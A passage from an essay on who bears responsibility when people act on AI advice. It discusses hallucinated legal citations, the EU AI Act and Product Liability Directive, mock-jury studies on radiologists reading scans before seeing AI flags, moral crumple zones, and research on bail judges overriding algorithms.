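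Requiring people to verify the court cases an AI cites is fair because anyone can look up a case in minutes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that following a machine without consulting readily available evidence against it plausibly counts as negligence. A duty to verify would help much less with forecasts, because nobody can look up next year's default rate.

Even in law, the check covers only the most obvious errors. Hicks notes that AI also cites real cases for points they do not make, relies on decisions that courts have set aside, and concedes arguments the client could have won. If lawyers check only whether a case exists, the number of sanctions could fall while clients still get bad briefs. Outside the courts, there is no opposing lawyer who gains from finding a mistake, and even invented sources often get through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimated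 that scientific papers contained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, and found that journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

### What employers and public bodies owe

Punishing the individual can leave the employer untouched. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing contained invented quotations from real cases. When told of this, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct what the filing said about the cases. He led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The policy may have been serious, but it did not stop the person in charge of it from submitting the invented quotations. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not punish the firm.

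Organizations have had less success blaming the AI itself. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds for bereavement travel. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them (quoted in Willison, 2026). He points out that if companies could escape liability by blaming faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace human staff with it.

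The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must state each system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret, disregard or override its output. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

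Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. When police or other users identify someone with a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, the Act generally requires at least two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

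The EU has postponed most of these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is weak. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a general warning about AI errors reduced reliance on wrong advice in one study and had little effect in another. Employees' authority to override the AI may matter more, but only if overriding it doesn't damage their careers.

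European data protection law already limits decisions made by computer alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rules by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

### What developers owe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The developer can't reduce its liability to a patient by showing that a doctor should have caught the error.

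The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so someone who loses their savings on a chatbot's market forecast cannot claim under it. It may also exclude some bad advice, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court used similar reasoning about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, although the advice injured a reader. A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also just information, while an injured user could reply that the software that produced it was defective.

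A prediction tool is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so occasional errors alone do not make it defective. Courts also consider how the maker presented the tool, which gives developers a good reason not to exaggerate its accuracy but also a reason to attach warnings to everything.

Such warnings have already helped a developer in an American court. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely stated that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users that its output could be false and the journalist who saw the accusation had reason not to believe it. The decision was reasonable on those facts, since the journalist checked the accusation and published nothing. Applied generally, it would let developers avoid liability by issuing warnings that do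 little to protect users.

The United States has no federal law that specifies who is liable for harmful AI advice. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. Meanwhile, courts have applied existing law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. Patients' families have also sued UnitedHealth over its use of the rehabilitation algorithm, and in 2025 a judge let their contract claims proceed.

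### Recording one's own judgment first

Process accountability needs evidence of how someone decided. People can provide it by recording their own answer before they see the AI's. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a mock-jury experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in *Nature Health*, which suggests that this would also protect them from blame.

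AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a study in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. A doctor then gave the patient a drug that worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. In the team's earlier study of the same case, 56.3% sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI. Reading the scan first therefore seems to remove the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI.

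The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the process. But the radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's result also read it twice. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, acknowledges that either the order or the second reading could have made the difference. The experiment also did not cover a radiologist who gets the first reading right and then abandons it because the AI found nothing. A written record of that first reading could look very bad for the radiologist in court.

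Some evidence suggests that people make better decisions when they answer before seeing an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide before they saw it. Taken together, these methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but people liked them less. Answering first does not guarantee better decisions, since most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order and people still followed wrong advice.

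The opposite danger is stubbornness. Tetlock and colleagues' participants mostly defended positions they had already taken, so a doctor who signs a first diagnosis may look for reasons to keep it even when the AI correctly disagrees. An employer could reduce this risk by treating first answers as provisional and never penalizing people merely for changing them.

An organization that records first answers could also check whether its staff use the AI well. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 150 scans with a yes-or-no answer, and later tests show that the AI was right on 100 of them and the doctor on 50. The doctor switches to the AI's answer on 90 of the 100 and on 30 of the 50. The final answers are right in 90 + 20 = 110 cases, compared with 50 for the doctor alone and 100 for always following the AI. The doctor did better than either alternative despite following 60% of the AI's wrong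 advice. A hospital could not work this out from the final answers alone.

### Oversight that protects the system

The public policy researcher Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy and their overrides often make decisions worse. The policies then make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to front-line staff. Spatola, in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, also warns that oversight may become "a procedural checkpoint" that preserves accountability in name only.

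Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision in question and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence. This is much more demanding than the AI Act, since a deployer can meet the Act's staffing duty by assigning trained people without showing that they catch errors. Green's requirements would delay adoption, which matters if the algorithm is better than the staff it would help.

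In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how those staff can take the blame when an automated system they have little control over fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but because of automation, they had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

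A nurse who has 30 seconds to review each alert from a prediction tool could be blamed for missing a case. Punishing the nurse would not create more time to review alerts, and it would give the hospital that set the workload less reason to change it. Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings deserve less sympathy, because they chose the tool and could have checked its output.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

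Many of these rules assume that a person who feels free to override an AI will improve its decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this with bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judges often overrode it. The researchers counted how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again. They compared this with an estimate of what the number would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

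The study held each judge's release rate fixed so that a judge didn't look worse merely for being more lenient. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, it compared judges of different leniency who received cases more or less at random.

When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done. Nearly 70% would have done better by picking their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The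 less successful judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

These results concern one city and one algorithm, but Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings elsewhere. Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires, and when doctors departed from guidelines for a heart condition, there was usually no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't fit.

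A rule that merely produces more overrides could therefore reduce accuracy. If the bank in the earlier example penalized the loan officer four times as heavily for following wrong advice as for a mistaken override, the officer would face a lower expected penalty by overriding the AI whenever there was more than a 20% chance that it was wrong. Over 100 applicants for whom that chance was 30%, overriding would make the officer look independent but would lead to 70 mistakes, compared with 30 from following the AI.

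Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled decision-makers and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled. A court would first have to identify the most and least skilled judges. It would need outcomes for more than 3,000 released defendants per judge to detect a gap of 2.4 points reliably, according to the formula for comparing two advisors.
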